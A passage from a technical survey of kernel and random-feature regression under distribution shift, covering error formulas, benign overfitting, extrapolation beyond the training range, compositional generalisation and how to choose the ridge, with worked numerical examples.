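When q is at most 2, the error per unit of test variance in a direction falls steadily as L rises, and the order holds. When more noise raises q above 2, this error is largest for partly learned directions. For q = 4, it is b² at L = 0, 1.25b² at L = 0.5 and 0.37b² at L = 0.9. Moving test variance from unlearned to half-learned directions then increases the total error, even though the shift counts as easier under the order.

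For random features, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift never has a lower bias than an easier one with the same total test variance. The same holds for the total error if the noise variance is no larger than a constant ω. A random feature has a linear part and a nonlinear part, and in high dimensions the nonlinear part acts like independent noise. For inputs with an average variance of 1, ω is the ratio of the nonlinear part's variance to the linear part's, about 0.36 for the ReLU, and it acts as an additional ridge. In one of their calculations, easier shifts had lower errors when the noise variance was 0.25 but higher errors when it was 4.

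Many pairs of shifts cannot be ordered. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example in which the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, each in a quarter of the directions. One shift changes them to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and another to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. Which shift gives the larger error depends on the number of features and on the function g. In linear regression without noise or a ridge, it depends on the sample size. With 28 examples for every 100 dimensions, the error is 81% of the target's power under the first shift and 79% under the second. With 60 examples, the errors are 48% and 53%, because the second shift puts most of the test variance in the directions that the regression learns last.

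Changing the overall scale of the inputs only multiplies the error in linear regression, but in a random-feature model it also changes which part of the activation function g the inputs reach. For g(z) = z·exp(−z²), reducing the average input variance from 1 to 0.25 makes the linear part of each feature 2.8 times as steep. A model that has learned the right weights then overestimates the target by that factor, and adding features can increase the bias. The ReLU avoids this because its linear part has the same slope at every scale.

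The order also depends on the target using all directions equally. Before any training, the error is the target's power on the test inputs. If the target depends only on the direction with the most training variance, moving test variance to other directions lowers this error, even though the shift ranks as hard in the order.

### More features and the straight-line relation

When there are more random features than training examples and no ridge, the number of features n enters the error in a very simple way. Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula then has the form

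E = A + G·P/(n − P)

where A and G depend on the test distribution but not on n. A is the error with unlimited features. The second term is the extra variance that comes from having only a limited random set of them. It becomes infinite when n = P, the point at which the model has just enough features to fit every label.

Suppose A′ and G′ are the corresponding values for a shifted test distribution. Both errors depend on n only through P/(n − P), so eliminating that quantity gives

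E_shifted = A′ + (G′/G)(E_matched − A)

Models that differ only in their number of features therefore lie on a straight line when one plots shifted error against matched error. If the total variance does not change, the slope is

G′/G = (ω + Ũ)/(ω + U)

U is the average of σ_ρ²(1 − L_ρ) over directions, and Ũ is the same average with σ̃_ρ² in place of σ_ρ². The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one.

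A hard shift with G′ larger than G also explains why more features make the model more robust. The gap between the two errors is (A′ − A) + (G′ − G)·P/(n − P), which shrinks as n grows. For example, suppose a quarter of the input directions have variance 3 in training and the rest have variance 1/3. In testing, the variances are 1/7 and 9/7, so the total is unchanged. With ReLU features, two examples per input dimension, label noise of 0.01 and a target of power 1, the formula gives:

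| Features per example | Matched error | Shifted error | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.501 | 0.245 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.256 | 0.165 | 2.8 |
| Unlimited | 0.073 | 0.229 | 0.156 | 3.1 |

All four rows lie on the line E_shifted = 0.12 + 1.48 E_matched. Adding features lowers both errors and narrows the difference between them, but most of that difference remains however many features the model has. The ratio of shifted to matched error increases. Larger models are therefore more robust here if robustness means a smaller absolute gap, as Tripuraneni and colleagues define it, but not if it means a smaller ratio.

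The line is exact only without a ridge and with more features than examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that a small ridge bends it very slightly, while having fewer features than examples curves it strongly. Researchers have observed similar lines among real networks, which differ in much more than their number of features.

### Interpolating noisy labels

Tripuraneni and colleagues' guarantees for the total error require fairly low label noise. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) focus on the error that noise causes. They study linear regression without a ridge penalty and with more dimensions than examples, so the fitted function passes through every noisy label.

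The training inputs have k leading directions with large variance and a long tail of directions with small variance. The regression learns the leading weights well and spreads most of the remaining noise thinly over the tail, where it does little harm. This is called benign overfitting. The tail acts as a ridge penalty, like the weak modes in the second section.

A shift multiplies the variance in the leading directions by h and the variance in the tail by t. In the shifted formula, noise adds ε²γ′/(1 − γ) to the error. The leading directions have learned fractions near 1 and contribute about hk/P to γ′. In the tail, L_ρ is roughly Pη_ρ/κ, and κ is roughly the sum of the tail eigenvalues. This gives

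γ′ ≈ hk/P + tP/R

where R is the square of the summed tail variances divided by the sum of their squares. If all tail directions have the same variance, R is simply their number. Mallinar and colleagues obtained the same two terms by a different route. They proved bounds that hold with high probability for a finite sample, assuming that C and C̃ have the same principal directions and that the rescaled inputs have independent components with light tails.

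They call a shift beneficial if it lowers the error and malignant if it raises it. The error from noise falls when h and t are both below 1 and rises when both are above 1. If one is above 1 and the other below, the outcome depends on which change in γ′ is larger in magnitude, (h − 1)k/P from the leading directions or (t − 1)P/R from the tail. In what they call mild overparameterisation, the tail is moderately long and its change is larger. In severe overparameterisation, the tail is so long that P/R is tiny, and the change from the leading directions is larger.

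One of their simulations used 500 examples in 4,900 dimensions, with 70 leading directions of variance 1 and a tail of variance 0.005. The beneficial shift multiplied the leading variances by h = 1.125 and the tail variances by t = 0.65, while the malignant one used h = 0.875 and t = 1.35. Solving for κ in the shifted formula gives errors from noise of 0.257ε² without a shift, 0.243ε² for the beneficial shift and 0.271ε² for the malignant one. The simulation showed the same ranking, and the differences widened as the noise increased. Total input variance alone is a poor guide to whether a shift does harm, since the beneficial shift raises it slightly, from 94.15 to 94.45, and the malignant one lowers it to 93.85.

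Mallinar and colleagues report a bias below 10⁻¹⁶ in this simulation, which cannot be right under their own definition, because 500 examples leave most of a random target in 4,900 dimensions undetermined. The shifted formula gives a noise-free error of about 0.005, which is still small compared with the error from noise of variance 1.

In another simulation, they kept 60 examples and 10 leading directions, with h = 2 and t = 0.1, and varied the length of the tail. As the tail grew, the shift changed from malignant to beneficial while there were still fewer dimensions than examples, then back to malignant once there were many more dimensions than examples. The shifted formula gives crossovers at about 21 and 235 dimensions. The approximate expression for γ′ gives 334 for the second because it ignores the ten examples' worth of learning that the leading directions use up. Mallinar and colleagues'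 bounds don't specify constant factors, so they show which term dominates when one is much larger but cannot locate the crossovers.

The tests on real images used CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks, which have 3,072 dimensions, and corrupted versions of the test images. The linear model was more accurate on blurred images, which have less variance, than on clean ones. It was less accurate on images with random pixel noise, which increases the variance in the tail. With 2,000 training images and no label noise, the excess classification error was 0.30 on blurred images and 0.47 on noisy ones. With 500 training images, the figures were 0.25 and 0.31. The model did better with fewer examples because 2,000 is closer than 500 to the double-descent peak at 3,072.

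Applying both corruptions lowered the leading variances and raised the tail variances. As the theory predicts, this improved accuracy under severe overparameterisation and reduced it under mild overparameterisation. The smaller training set is the severe case by the paper's definition, although the paper's text swaps the two terms. The images do not meet the theory's assumptions, because corruption changes their principal directions and their labels are not generated by a linear function.

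### Whether the three accounts agree

With unlimited random features and no change in total variance, Tripuraneni and colleagues' error formula is the same as Canatar and colleagues' formula for linear regression under distribution shift, but with a larger ridge. Tripuraneni and colleagues' derivation does not use the replica method, and neither does the later one by Atanasov and colleagues.

Mallinar and colleagues present their results as a departure from this earlier work, which they summarise as a rule that a shift hurts if it raises the total variance and helps if it lowers it. This summary omits a condition, because the order of difficulty also requires the ratio of test to training variance to change steadily from weak to strong directions. In the simulation with 4,900 dimensions, the beneficial shift raises the total variance while favouring the strong directions, so the order does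 not cover it.

A real conflict appears when the total variance stays fixed and the tail is very long. Take the same 70 leading directions and 500 examples, but spread the tail's total variance over ten times as many directions. Let t = 0.65 and h = 1.12, which leaves the total unchanged. The order classes this shift as easy, while Mallinar and colleagues' rule for severe overparameterisation classes it as malignant. For a target of power 1 with equal weights in all directions, the shifted formula gives

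0.293 + 0.154ε² without the shift

0.209 + 0.168ε² with the shift

The shift makes the target easier to predict but amplifies the effect of noise. It lowers the error when the noise variance is less than about six times the target's power and raises it otherwise. The disagreement is therefore due to the amount of noise. Mallinar and colleagues use a target vector of length 1, which gives the target a power of 0.019 in their 4,900-dimensional simulation, so noise of variance 1 is about 50 times as strong.

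Noise also explains how Canatar and colleagues can show that fewer training directions can be better, while Mallinar and colleagues show that a longer tail makes a model more robust. In the solved case with 40 examples, increasing the number of training directions from 60 to 120 raises the noise-free error from 0.33 to 0.67 when those directions cover the whole target, but lowers the error from noise from 2ε² to 0.5ε² for σ² = 1. A long tail of weak directions gives much of this reduction in the error from noise with a smaller increase in noise-free error, because each weak direction takes up only a little of the learning capacity that the examples provide.

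The longer tail protects only against shifts in the tail. The leading directions contribute hk/P to γ′ regardless of R, so only more examples can reduce their part of the error.

Overparameterisation also means different things in the two theories. Tripuraneni and colleagues add random features while the input distribution stays the same, whereas Mallinar and colleagues add input dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues varied both the width and the input dimension of ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 200 examples. With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks responded to beneficial and malignant shifts much as the linear model did. With 20 dimensions, both kinds of shift raised the error, at widths of both 512 and 2,048. An image network with 11.7 million parameters, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, behaved like the low-dimensional networks. Blur and noise both reduced its accuracy,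 though blur reduced it less.

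## Test inputs from regions or combinations absent from training

In most of the MNIST experiments by Canatar and colleagues, the shift only changed how often each image appeared. Many practical shifts also add inputs that the training distribution never produces. The density ratio is then infinite, so it no longer bounds the error. The formula for error under shift can still apply, because the kernel also determines the eigenfunctions' values at these inputs.

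### How the kernel extends each mode

The formula that extends a dataset's eigenvectors to new inputs has the same form for a continuous training distribution:

φ_ρ(x) = (1/η_ρ) ∫ K(x, x′) φ_ρ(x′) p(x′) dx′

The integral uses only the values of φ_ρ at training inputs. For a weak mode, the integral's positive and negative parts mostly cancel when x is in the training region, and dividing by the small η_ρ brings the mean square of φ_ρ back to 1. When x is outside the region, the parts may cancel less completely, and dividing by η_ρ can then make φ_ρ(x) very large.

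The kernel sets a limit on this growth. Any function f in its space satisfies f(x)² ≤ ‖f‖²K(x, x) at every input. The function √η_ρ φ_ρ has norm 1, so η_ρφ_ρ(x)² ≤ K(x, x), and averaging over the test inputs gives

O_ρρ ≤ (test average of K(x, x))/η_ρ

For a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x) is always 1, so a mode with eigenvalue 0.001 can have a mean square of at most 1,000 on the test inputs, however far they are from the training inputs.

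The kernel cos(π(x − x′)) from the first section shows how much a weak mode can increase test error. In this example, the training inputs are uniform between −a and a, the test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the model is fit without a ridge penalty to 100 examples with label noise of variance 0.1. The last two columns give the error from noise.

| Training range | Sine eigenvalue | O for the sine | Matched error | Shifted error |
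|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| a = 0.25 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.032 | 15.5 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| a = 0.01 | 0.00033 | 1,520 | 0.002 | 1.6 |

For a = 0.1, the square of the sine eigenfunction reaches 31, the maximum the bound allows, at x = ½. The matched error is the same in every row because, with no ridge and more examples than modes, it depends only on the number of modes, the sample size and the noise. Testing on held-out data from the training range would therefore not reveal the large errors outside it.

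### Waves and straight lines beyond the training range

Canatar and colleagues studied this problem with the N-wave version of the same kernel, Σ cos(kπ(x − x′)). Their target was the periodic function exp(cos(πx − θ)) + exp(cos(πx + θ)), shifted to have mean zero. With uniform training inputs, the average fitted function matched the target within the training range once P/N reached 1. Matching it outside the range took far more data, with P/N = 250 according to the paper's text and about 100 according to the figure caption. With Gaussian training inputs, P/N = 4 was enough for both a narrow and a wide distribution.

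They attribute the difference to the distributions' support, the region where inputs can occur. A Gaussian covers the whole line, so every test input counts as interpolation, whereas a uniform distribution leaves some regions empty and some eigenvalues effectively fall to zero. The eigenvalues are more fundamental to this explanation than the support. For N = 1, a Gaussian with the same variance as the uniform distribution on (−0.1, 0.1) also gives the sine an eigenvalue of 0.032, so unlimited support alone does not help. The two distributions differ more for kernels with many waves, because the weakest modes depend heavily on the few inputs in the Gaussian's tails.

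Canatar and colleagues also describe the error from the vanishing modes as irreducible, but the eigenvalues are tiny rather than zero, because no wave is a combination of the others on any interval. With no noise, ridge or rounding error, about 2N examples would determine the coefficients of all N sines and N cosines. The need for hundreds of times N examples is probably due to a small ridge or limited numerical precision. Their comparison also used the average fitted function, which leaves out variance, so a single training set with noisy labels could need even more examples.

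A linear target with a linear kernel has no such difficulty. The eigenfunctions are x_ρ/σ_ρ for both uniform and Gaussian inputs, and the error depends only on the variances. Doubling the range of the test inputs quadruples the error, whether or not the training inputs could have reached the new region. A linear function has only one slope per direction, and the training data determine it unless the inputs never vary in that direction.

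### Targets that the training data cannot tell apart

More data from the training distribution cannot distinguish two targets that agree on every possible training input. Among functions that fit the training data equally well, kernel regression selects the one with the smallest norm, so the kernel, which defines this norm, determines the predictions on other inputs.

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs using images whose top-left pixel is always red, then tested on an image where that pixel is yellow. The rule "cat or dog" fits the training data as well as a rule that gives the opposite answer when that pixel is yellow.

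To see what a kernel would do, let s be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and let t be 1 for a red pixel and −1 for a yellow one. The two rules are s and st. Suppose the kernel is w₁ss′ + w₂(st)(s′t′), with positive weights w₁ and w₂. Any function αs + (1 − α)st fits the training data, and its squared norm is

α²/w₁ + (1 − α)²/w₂

This is smallest at α = w₁/(w₁ + w₂). For an image with a yellow pixel, the prediction is then s(w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ + w₂). If w₁ is ten times w₂, the prediction is 0.82s, which gives the right class. If the weights are equal, the prediction is zero, and if w₂ is larger, the model classifies every cat as a dog.

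Aaronson and colleagues prefer rules that depend on few features. They prove that, with enough examples, every sufficiently sparse rule that fits the training data has low test error, as long as the features used by that rule and by the true one have the same distribution in training and testing. The other features can change arbitrarily. In the example, kernel regression does not meet this condition because its solution mixes both rules and so depends on the pixel.

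The error formula implicitly contains the same preference, because the expansion Σ a_ρφ_ρ describes the smallest-norm extension of the target. If the true target differs from this extension outside the training region, the difference has the same effect as a concept shift.

### Changing the length of the inputs to a ReLU network

A ReLU network without bias parameters doubles its output when its input doubles. Its NTK also scales with the length of each input, K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖k(cos θ), where θ is the angle between the inputs and the function k depends on the network's depth. Suppose every training input has length R, every test input has length R̃, and the directions have the same distribution in both sets.

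For any positive number c, K(cx, x′) = cK(x, x′). The extension formula then gives φ_ρ(cx) = cφ_ρ(x), so each eigenfunction is R̃/R times as large on the test inputs. Every product of two eigenfunctions grows by the square of this ratio:

O = (R̃²/R²) I

Both γ′ and the bias scale by the same factor, so the shifted error is R̃²/R² times the matched error. Doubling the length of the test inputs therefore quadruples the error.

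This result assumes that the target also scales with the length of the input. Class labels usually do not. For example, brightening a photograph of a cat does not change its label. If the network has learned such a target perfectly at length R, its predictions at length R̃ are R̃/R times the correct value, so the error is (R̃/R − 1)² times the target's power. At half the training length, the error is a quarter of the target's power, although the formula predicts no error.

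Canatar and colleagues tested a two-layer NTK with a training radius of 1 and test radii of 1 and ½. According to the figure caption, error is lower when the training and test radii are equal, as the theory predicts, but the formula predicts lower error at the test radius of ½. The caption may have the two cases reversed, or the reported order could come from a target that did not shrink with the radius.

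### Predictions far from the training data

With a Gaussian kernel, a test input far from the data has almost no similarity to any training input, so the prediction approaches zero. At three bandwidths from an input, the similarity is exp(−9), or about 0.0001. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes the same behaviour in Gaussian process regression, where the mean prediction approaches the prior mean.

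The overlap matrix O also falls to zero far from the training data, so the formula predicts almost no error there. That is correct only if the target also falls to zero. If the target stays near 1, the actual squared error approaches 1.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that, with the NTK of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, predictions instead become linear along every straight path away from the origin. The gap between the slope and its final value shrinks as 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments with finite networks of various depths and widths trained on nonlinear targets, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in the predictions along each path just outside the training range.

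Such networks can extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear along these paths. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which bends at the origin but is linear along each path.

Even a linear target requires suitable training data, because the network learns the slopes in opposite directions separately. For a one-dimensional network without biases, the similarity between a positive and a negative input is zero. If the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, the network predicts 2 at x = 2 but 0 at x = −2. Adding the example x = −1 with label −1 corrects this. In d dimensions, Xu and colleagues proved that 2d examples consisting of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives are enough to recover the target exactly. With random examples,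 the network converges to the linear target if the training region is connected and includes inputs in every direction. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some components of the training inputs were always negative or one was constant.

The limiting slope describes only distant inputs. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that predictions near the origin are quadratic when the origin is outside the training data. The ReLU NTK depends on an input's distance from the origin, so extrapolating near the origin is not equivalent to extrapolating far from it.

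Linear growth also means that predictions can become arbitrarily large. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and variance, can prevent this. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that including it once, anywhere in an infinitely wide fully connected ReLU network, keeps K(x, x) below a constant C for every input. By the earlier bound, O_ρρ is then at most C/η_ρ. The predictions are also bounded, because |f(x)| is at most √C times the norm of the fitted function.

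A bounded prediction can still be badly wrong. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 128 units on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. Networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off. This levelling off prevents extreme predictions, but the error grows when the target keeps rising.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found that the kernels that were most accurate on held-out training data were not the ones that behaved best outside the training region. How quickly similarity decays with distance determines the predictions there, and the training data contain no information about that region. In one dataset, a fixed Gaussian kernel gave intervals that included every test value but were twice as wide as the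 whole range of the target.

### When extrapolation works

Extrapolation can succeed if the target belongs to a suitably restricted class. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tested this on five physical systems that change abruptly at a critical point. They trained models on one side of the transition and tested them on the other, using no test data to choose the settings. The table shows the mean squared error divided by the target's variance in the test region.

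| Target | Polynomial | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of a magnet | 0.048 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Free energy of a mixture | 0.0014 | 0.00000009 | 0.32 |
| Energy of an electron in a vibrating lattice | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.30 |
| Temperature of a heated fluid | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Electron emission from a superconductor | 0.038 | 0.0083 | 0.11 |

The Gaussian processes used kernels built up from simpler ones to suit the data. These targets are unusually favourable, because each is a smooth function whose shape on one side of the transition helps predict its shape on the other. The heated fluid shows how much the results depend on the match between model and target. The fluid's true temperature profile in the test region does not change with heating strength, and the network's predictions happened to level off close to it. The network still located the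 transition with an error of 10.8%, against 2.1% for the Gaussian process.

Wei and colleagues also bounded the test error without using test labels. For a finite set of features, they computed the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix O, which is an upper bound on the ratio of test to training error even when the two regions do not overlap. This bound exceeded the measured ratio in all five systems. It is guaranteed only if the difference between the target and the fitted function also belongs to the restricted class, which was exactly true only for the magnet.

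Both the limit and the measured ratio tended to grow as a power of the distance between the training region and the transition. For random Fourier features, which are waves with randomly chosen frequencies, Wei and colleagues proved that the ratio cannot grow indefinitely. The reason is closely related to the 1/η_ρ bound. Because K(x, x) is bounded, no eigenvalue of O can exceed the maximum of K(x, x) divided by the smallest η_ρ. This upper bound can be very large, and the measured ratio levelled off clearly in only one of the systems.

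Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, derived convergence rates for extrapolating very smooth functions of many variables. Their results cover polynomials and certain neural networks, but not general kernels. The training inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the test inputs can have any distribution within a larger box that runs from −ω_i to ω_i in variable i.

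Polynomials show why leaving the training range is risky. A polynomial of degree n that stays between −1 and 1 on the training range can reach about ½ζⁿ at ω, where

ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1)

At ω = 1.25, ζ is 2, so a degree-10 polynomial can reach 512. A small error on the training range can grow by a factor of 512.

Adcock and colleagues assume that the target is holomorphic, meaning that it extends smoothly to complex inputs. A number b_i is smaller when the dependence on variable i is smoother, and a budget ε limits how far the box can extend. For a chosen q between 0 and 1, the largest error anywhere in the box falls as

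(P/log⁴P)^(1 − 1/q)

apart from a term for label noise. This requires the b_i to decay quickly enough and the sum of b_i(ζ(ω_i)^(2/q − 1) − 1) to be below ε. With ω_i = 1.25 for every variable and q = ½, the sum of the b_i must be below ε/7, and the error falls roughly as 1/P. With q = ⅔, the sum need only be below ε/3, but the error falls roughly as 1/√P.

For functions of a few variables, polynomial approximation within the training range can converge exponentially fast, but stable extrapolation converges only as a power of P. With infinitely many variables, the rate within the training range is already a power of P, and extending every side of the training box by a suitable constant factor leaves the exponent unchanged. If the target becomes smooth enough in later variables, the extension factor can grow across those variables, but the error then falls more slowly.

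### New combinations of familiar parts

A test input can also be new because it combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied inputs made of several components, such as a shape and a colour. Their kernels depend only on how many components two inputs share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

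They proved that such a model's prediction is a sum of values, one for each of the input's components or combinations of components that appeared in training. With two components, the prediction for an unseen pair is f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). The model can fit any labels on the training pairs by giving each pair its own value, but that value is not part of the prediction for a new pair.

This rules out some tasks. Suppose items belong to two hidden groups and the model must predict whether a pair comes from the same group. If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but the model cannot infer this in general, because whether two items match is not a sum of one value for each item.

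Addition does fit the required form, but the model still gets it wrong. Let each component stand for a whole number from −4 to 4, with the sum as the target, and let the training set contain every pair that includes a zero. For the pair (v, 0), the model can store the answer v partly in the value of the component v and partly in the value of the whole pair. If S is the kernel's weight on each component, scaled so that the pair has weight 1 − 2S, storing a fraction m in the component gives a squared norm proportional to

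m²/S + (1 − m)²/(1 − 2S)

This is smallest at m = S/(1 − S). For S = 0.4, m is ⅔, so the model predicts 4.67 for 3 + 4. It gets every training pair right and underestimates every new sum by a third.

Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Training on pairs that include any of p different numbers, with an average of zero, changes the fraction to

m = pS/(1 + (p − 2)S)

For S = 0.4 and p = 3, m rises to 0.86 because the component's value now helps fit three training pairs, while each pair's own value helps fit only one. The NTK-like kernels studied for very deep ReLU networks put almost all their weight on complete combinations, so the model acts like a lookup table.

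A different failure arises when the training data contain a shortcut. In another task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the correct category. If the training data omit every case where the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1, a rule based on context alone is right in two thirds of the training cases but wrong in all the omitted ones. Depending on the kernel, the model got either all or none of the omitted cases right.

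Lippl and Stachenfeld found similar failures in image networks trained on pairs of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 pictures. The networks' answers to new sums were too small but roughly proportional to the correct ones, and training on more numbers reduced the shortfall. When the training data for the context task omitted the full set of cases described above, the networks did worse than chance.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studies inputs made of d bits, each 1 or −1. Any function of these bits is a weighted sum of products of them, and a product's degree is the number of bits it contains. The paper proves that random-feature models with suitable activation functions choose the solution with the least weight on high-degree products. The result applies to targets that depend on a fixed number of bits, in the limit of many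 features and large d. It holds because the weight of a degree-k product in the kernel's spectrum shrinks as 1/dᵏ.

For example, let the target be x₀x₁, and suppose that x₀ = x₁ = −1 never occurs in training. Every function of the form

x₀x₁ + c(1 − x₀)(1 − x₁)

fits the training data, because the second term is zero unless both bits are −1. With kernel weights of 1 for the constant, 1/d for each bit and 1/d² for the product, the squared norm is

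c² + 2dc² + d²(1 + c)²

The minimum is at c = −d²/(d + 1)². At the missing combination, the model predicts 1 + 4c, which is −2.52 for d = 15 and approaches −3 as d grows. The correct answer is 1. In the limit, the fitted function is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which has no product term. Changing either bit from 1 to −1 lowers the output by 2 in the training data, and the model adds the two changes.

Abbe and colleagues use the same preference to explain why models often fail on longer versions of a problem. Suppose the target is the product of ten bits and no training input has more than five bits equal to −1. A polynomial of degree five fits all of these inputs, but its mean squared error over all inputs exceeds 15,876, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

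Transformers, which are not kernel models, learned nearly the same low-degree solutions in Abbe and colleagues' experiments with 15 bits. The preference for low degree is weaker with ReLU features, and models with the activation function z² do not favour single bits over products of two. For real-valued inputs, *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) proved a similar result for polynomial activations when the features are small, and found a case where the result fails when they are not.

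## Adjusting the ridge, the sample weights and the training data to a shift

A user who knows roughly how the test inputs will differ from the training inputs can prepare by changing the ridge, giving some training examples more weight than others, or changing which examples the model trains on.

### When the best ridge does not depend on the shift

The ridge λ trades bias against variance, and a shift changes how much each of them adds to the test error. One might therefore expect every shift to need its own ridge. Canatar and colleagues found otherwise in their solved linear case, where the training inputs vary equally in M_r of the D directions and the test inputs vary equally in all of them. The best ridge there is

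λ* = (M_r/D)ε²

The test variance multiplies the whole error, so it does not change which ridge minimises it. The best ridge does not depend on the sample size either. This formula assumes that the target lies entirely in the training directions. If only a share S of its squared weights lies there, the best ridge is (M_r/D)ε²/S instead.

A good ridge can reverse which training distribution gives the lower error. In the earlier case with 40 noisy examples, training on the 40 relevant directions put the model at its double-descent peak, so it did worse than a model trained on all 120 directions. With the best ridge for each model, the errors are 0.27 for 40 directions and 0.71 for 120.

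Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, proved more generally that if the weights of a linear target are random and independent with variance b² in every direction, the best ridge is ε²/(Db²) for any training and test covariances. As in Gaussian process regression, such a target is a random function whose covariance is proportional to the kernel, and kernel regression with this ridge gives the best linear estimate of its value at each input. Changing how often each input appears in testing therefore cannot change the best ridge. The same argument works for other kernels if the squared coefficients a_ρ² are, on average, proportional to the eigenvalues η_ρ.

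Because of this result, the user can tune the ridge on unshifted data. Patil and colleagues point out that generalised cross-validation then finds the best ridge for the shifted test inputs too.

Tripuraneni and colleagues reached the same conclusion for random features, again with a random target that uses all directions equally. With unlimited features and no change in total variance, the best ridge λ is proportional to ε² − ω, where ε² is the noise variance and ω is the additional ridge from the nonlinear part of the features. If ε² is below ω, the features already add too much ridge, and the best λ is negative even without a shift.

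When the number of features is limited, selecting them at random adds variance that depends on the shift, so the best ridge also depends on the shift. In one calculation with fewer features than examples, the best ridge was much larger for hard shifts than for unshifted data. As the number of features grew, the error under shift also passed through a peak when the ridge was tuned on unshifted data, but not when it was tuned on the shifted distribution.

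### Targets that favour some directions

Real targets rarely use all directions equally. Suppose there are twice as many input directions as training examples, and the training inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The target has power 1 and depends on a single direction, and the noise variance is 0.01. The test inputs differ from the training inputs only in their variance along the target's direction. The shifted error formula gives:

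| Test variance along the target | Best λ | Error at the best λ | Error at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.067 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| ¼ | 1.8 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

With λ = 0, the effective ridge κ is 0.5 and the regression learns half of each coefficient. Setting λ to −0.067 lowers κ to 0.33 and raises the learned fraction to 0.6. This reduces bias and increases variance, which is worthwhile when the shift multiplies the bias by four. When the shift divides the bias by four, variance matters more and a large ridge is best.

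A negative ridge works only while the matrix K + λI remains positive definite. In this example, the smallest eigenvalue of K is about 0.086, so λ must stay above −0.086.

Patil and colleagues derived conditions for the sign of the best ridge. If the training inputs vary equally in all directions and D exceeds P, the best ridge is negative when

(test variance along the target)/(average test variance) > 1 + (D/(D − P))³ × ε²/(target's power)

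In the example, the right side is 1.08. Noise raises this threshold, and so does a sample size close to the number of directions, because both make extra variance add more to the error. With more examples than directions, a covariate shift never makes the best ridge negative. A concept shift can, for instance if the target's weights are twice as large in testing as in training. The fitted function should then be larger than the one that best fits the training labels.

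They tested this on MNIST with a linear model on 1,000 random Fourier features, trained on 64 images to predict the value of the digit. They removed some digits from the test set and found the best ridge for the rest, averaging over 100 training sets. The values below follow their convention of averaging the squared errors instead of summing them.

| Digits missing from the test set | Best ridge |
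|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.48 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1.44 |

According to the table's caption, the best ridge becomes steadily more negative as the shift grows, but the last value is the largest. Patil and colleagues suggest that removing the 1s weakened the alignment between the target and the test inputs. The size of a shift therefore does not reliably predict the best ridge.

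Tuning the ridge to the shift also removes double descent. Patil and colleagues proved that the error at the best ridge never rises with more data, for any covariate or concept shift. Finding that ridge is harder, and they leave the problem open for targets that favour some directions. A user could tune λ on labelled test examples. Without them, the user could estimate the target coefficients and the overlap matrix O and put them into the shifted error formula, but mistakes in those estimates would carry over to the ridge.

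### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting makes the training set resemble the test distribution. Each example receives the weight w(x) = p̃(x)/p(x), the density ratio at its input, and the regression minimises

½ Σ w(x_μ)(f(x_μ) − y_μ)² + ½λ‖f‖²

On average over training sets, the weighted sum of squared errors for a fixed function f equals P times its mean squared error on the test distribution. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression*, by Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues (2025), gives the solution, which in the notation used here is

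f(x) = k(x)(K + λW⁻¹)⁻¹y

where W is the diagonal matrix of weights. In effect, each example has its own ridge, λ/w(x_μ), so the regression fits the labels more closely where test inputs are common. In the two-point example from the first section, with λ = ½, the predictions were 0.625 and 0.125 for labels of 1 and 0. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 change them to 0.72 and 0.21.

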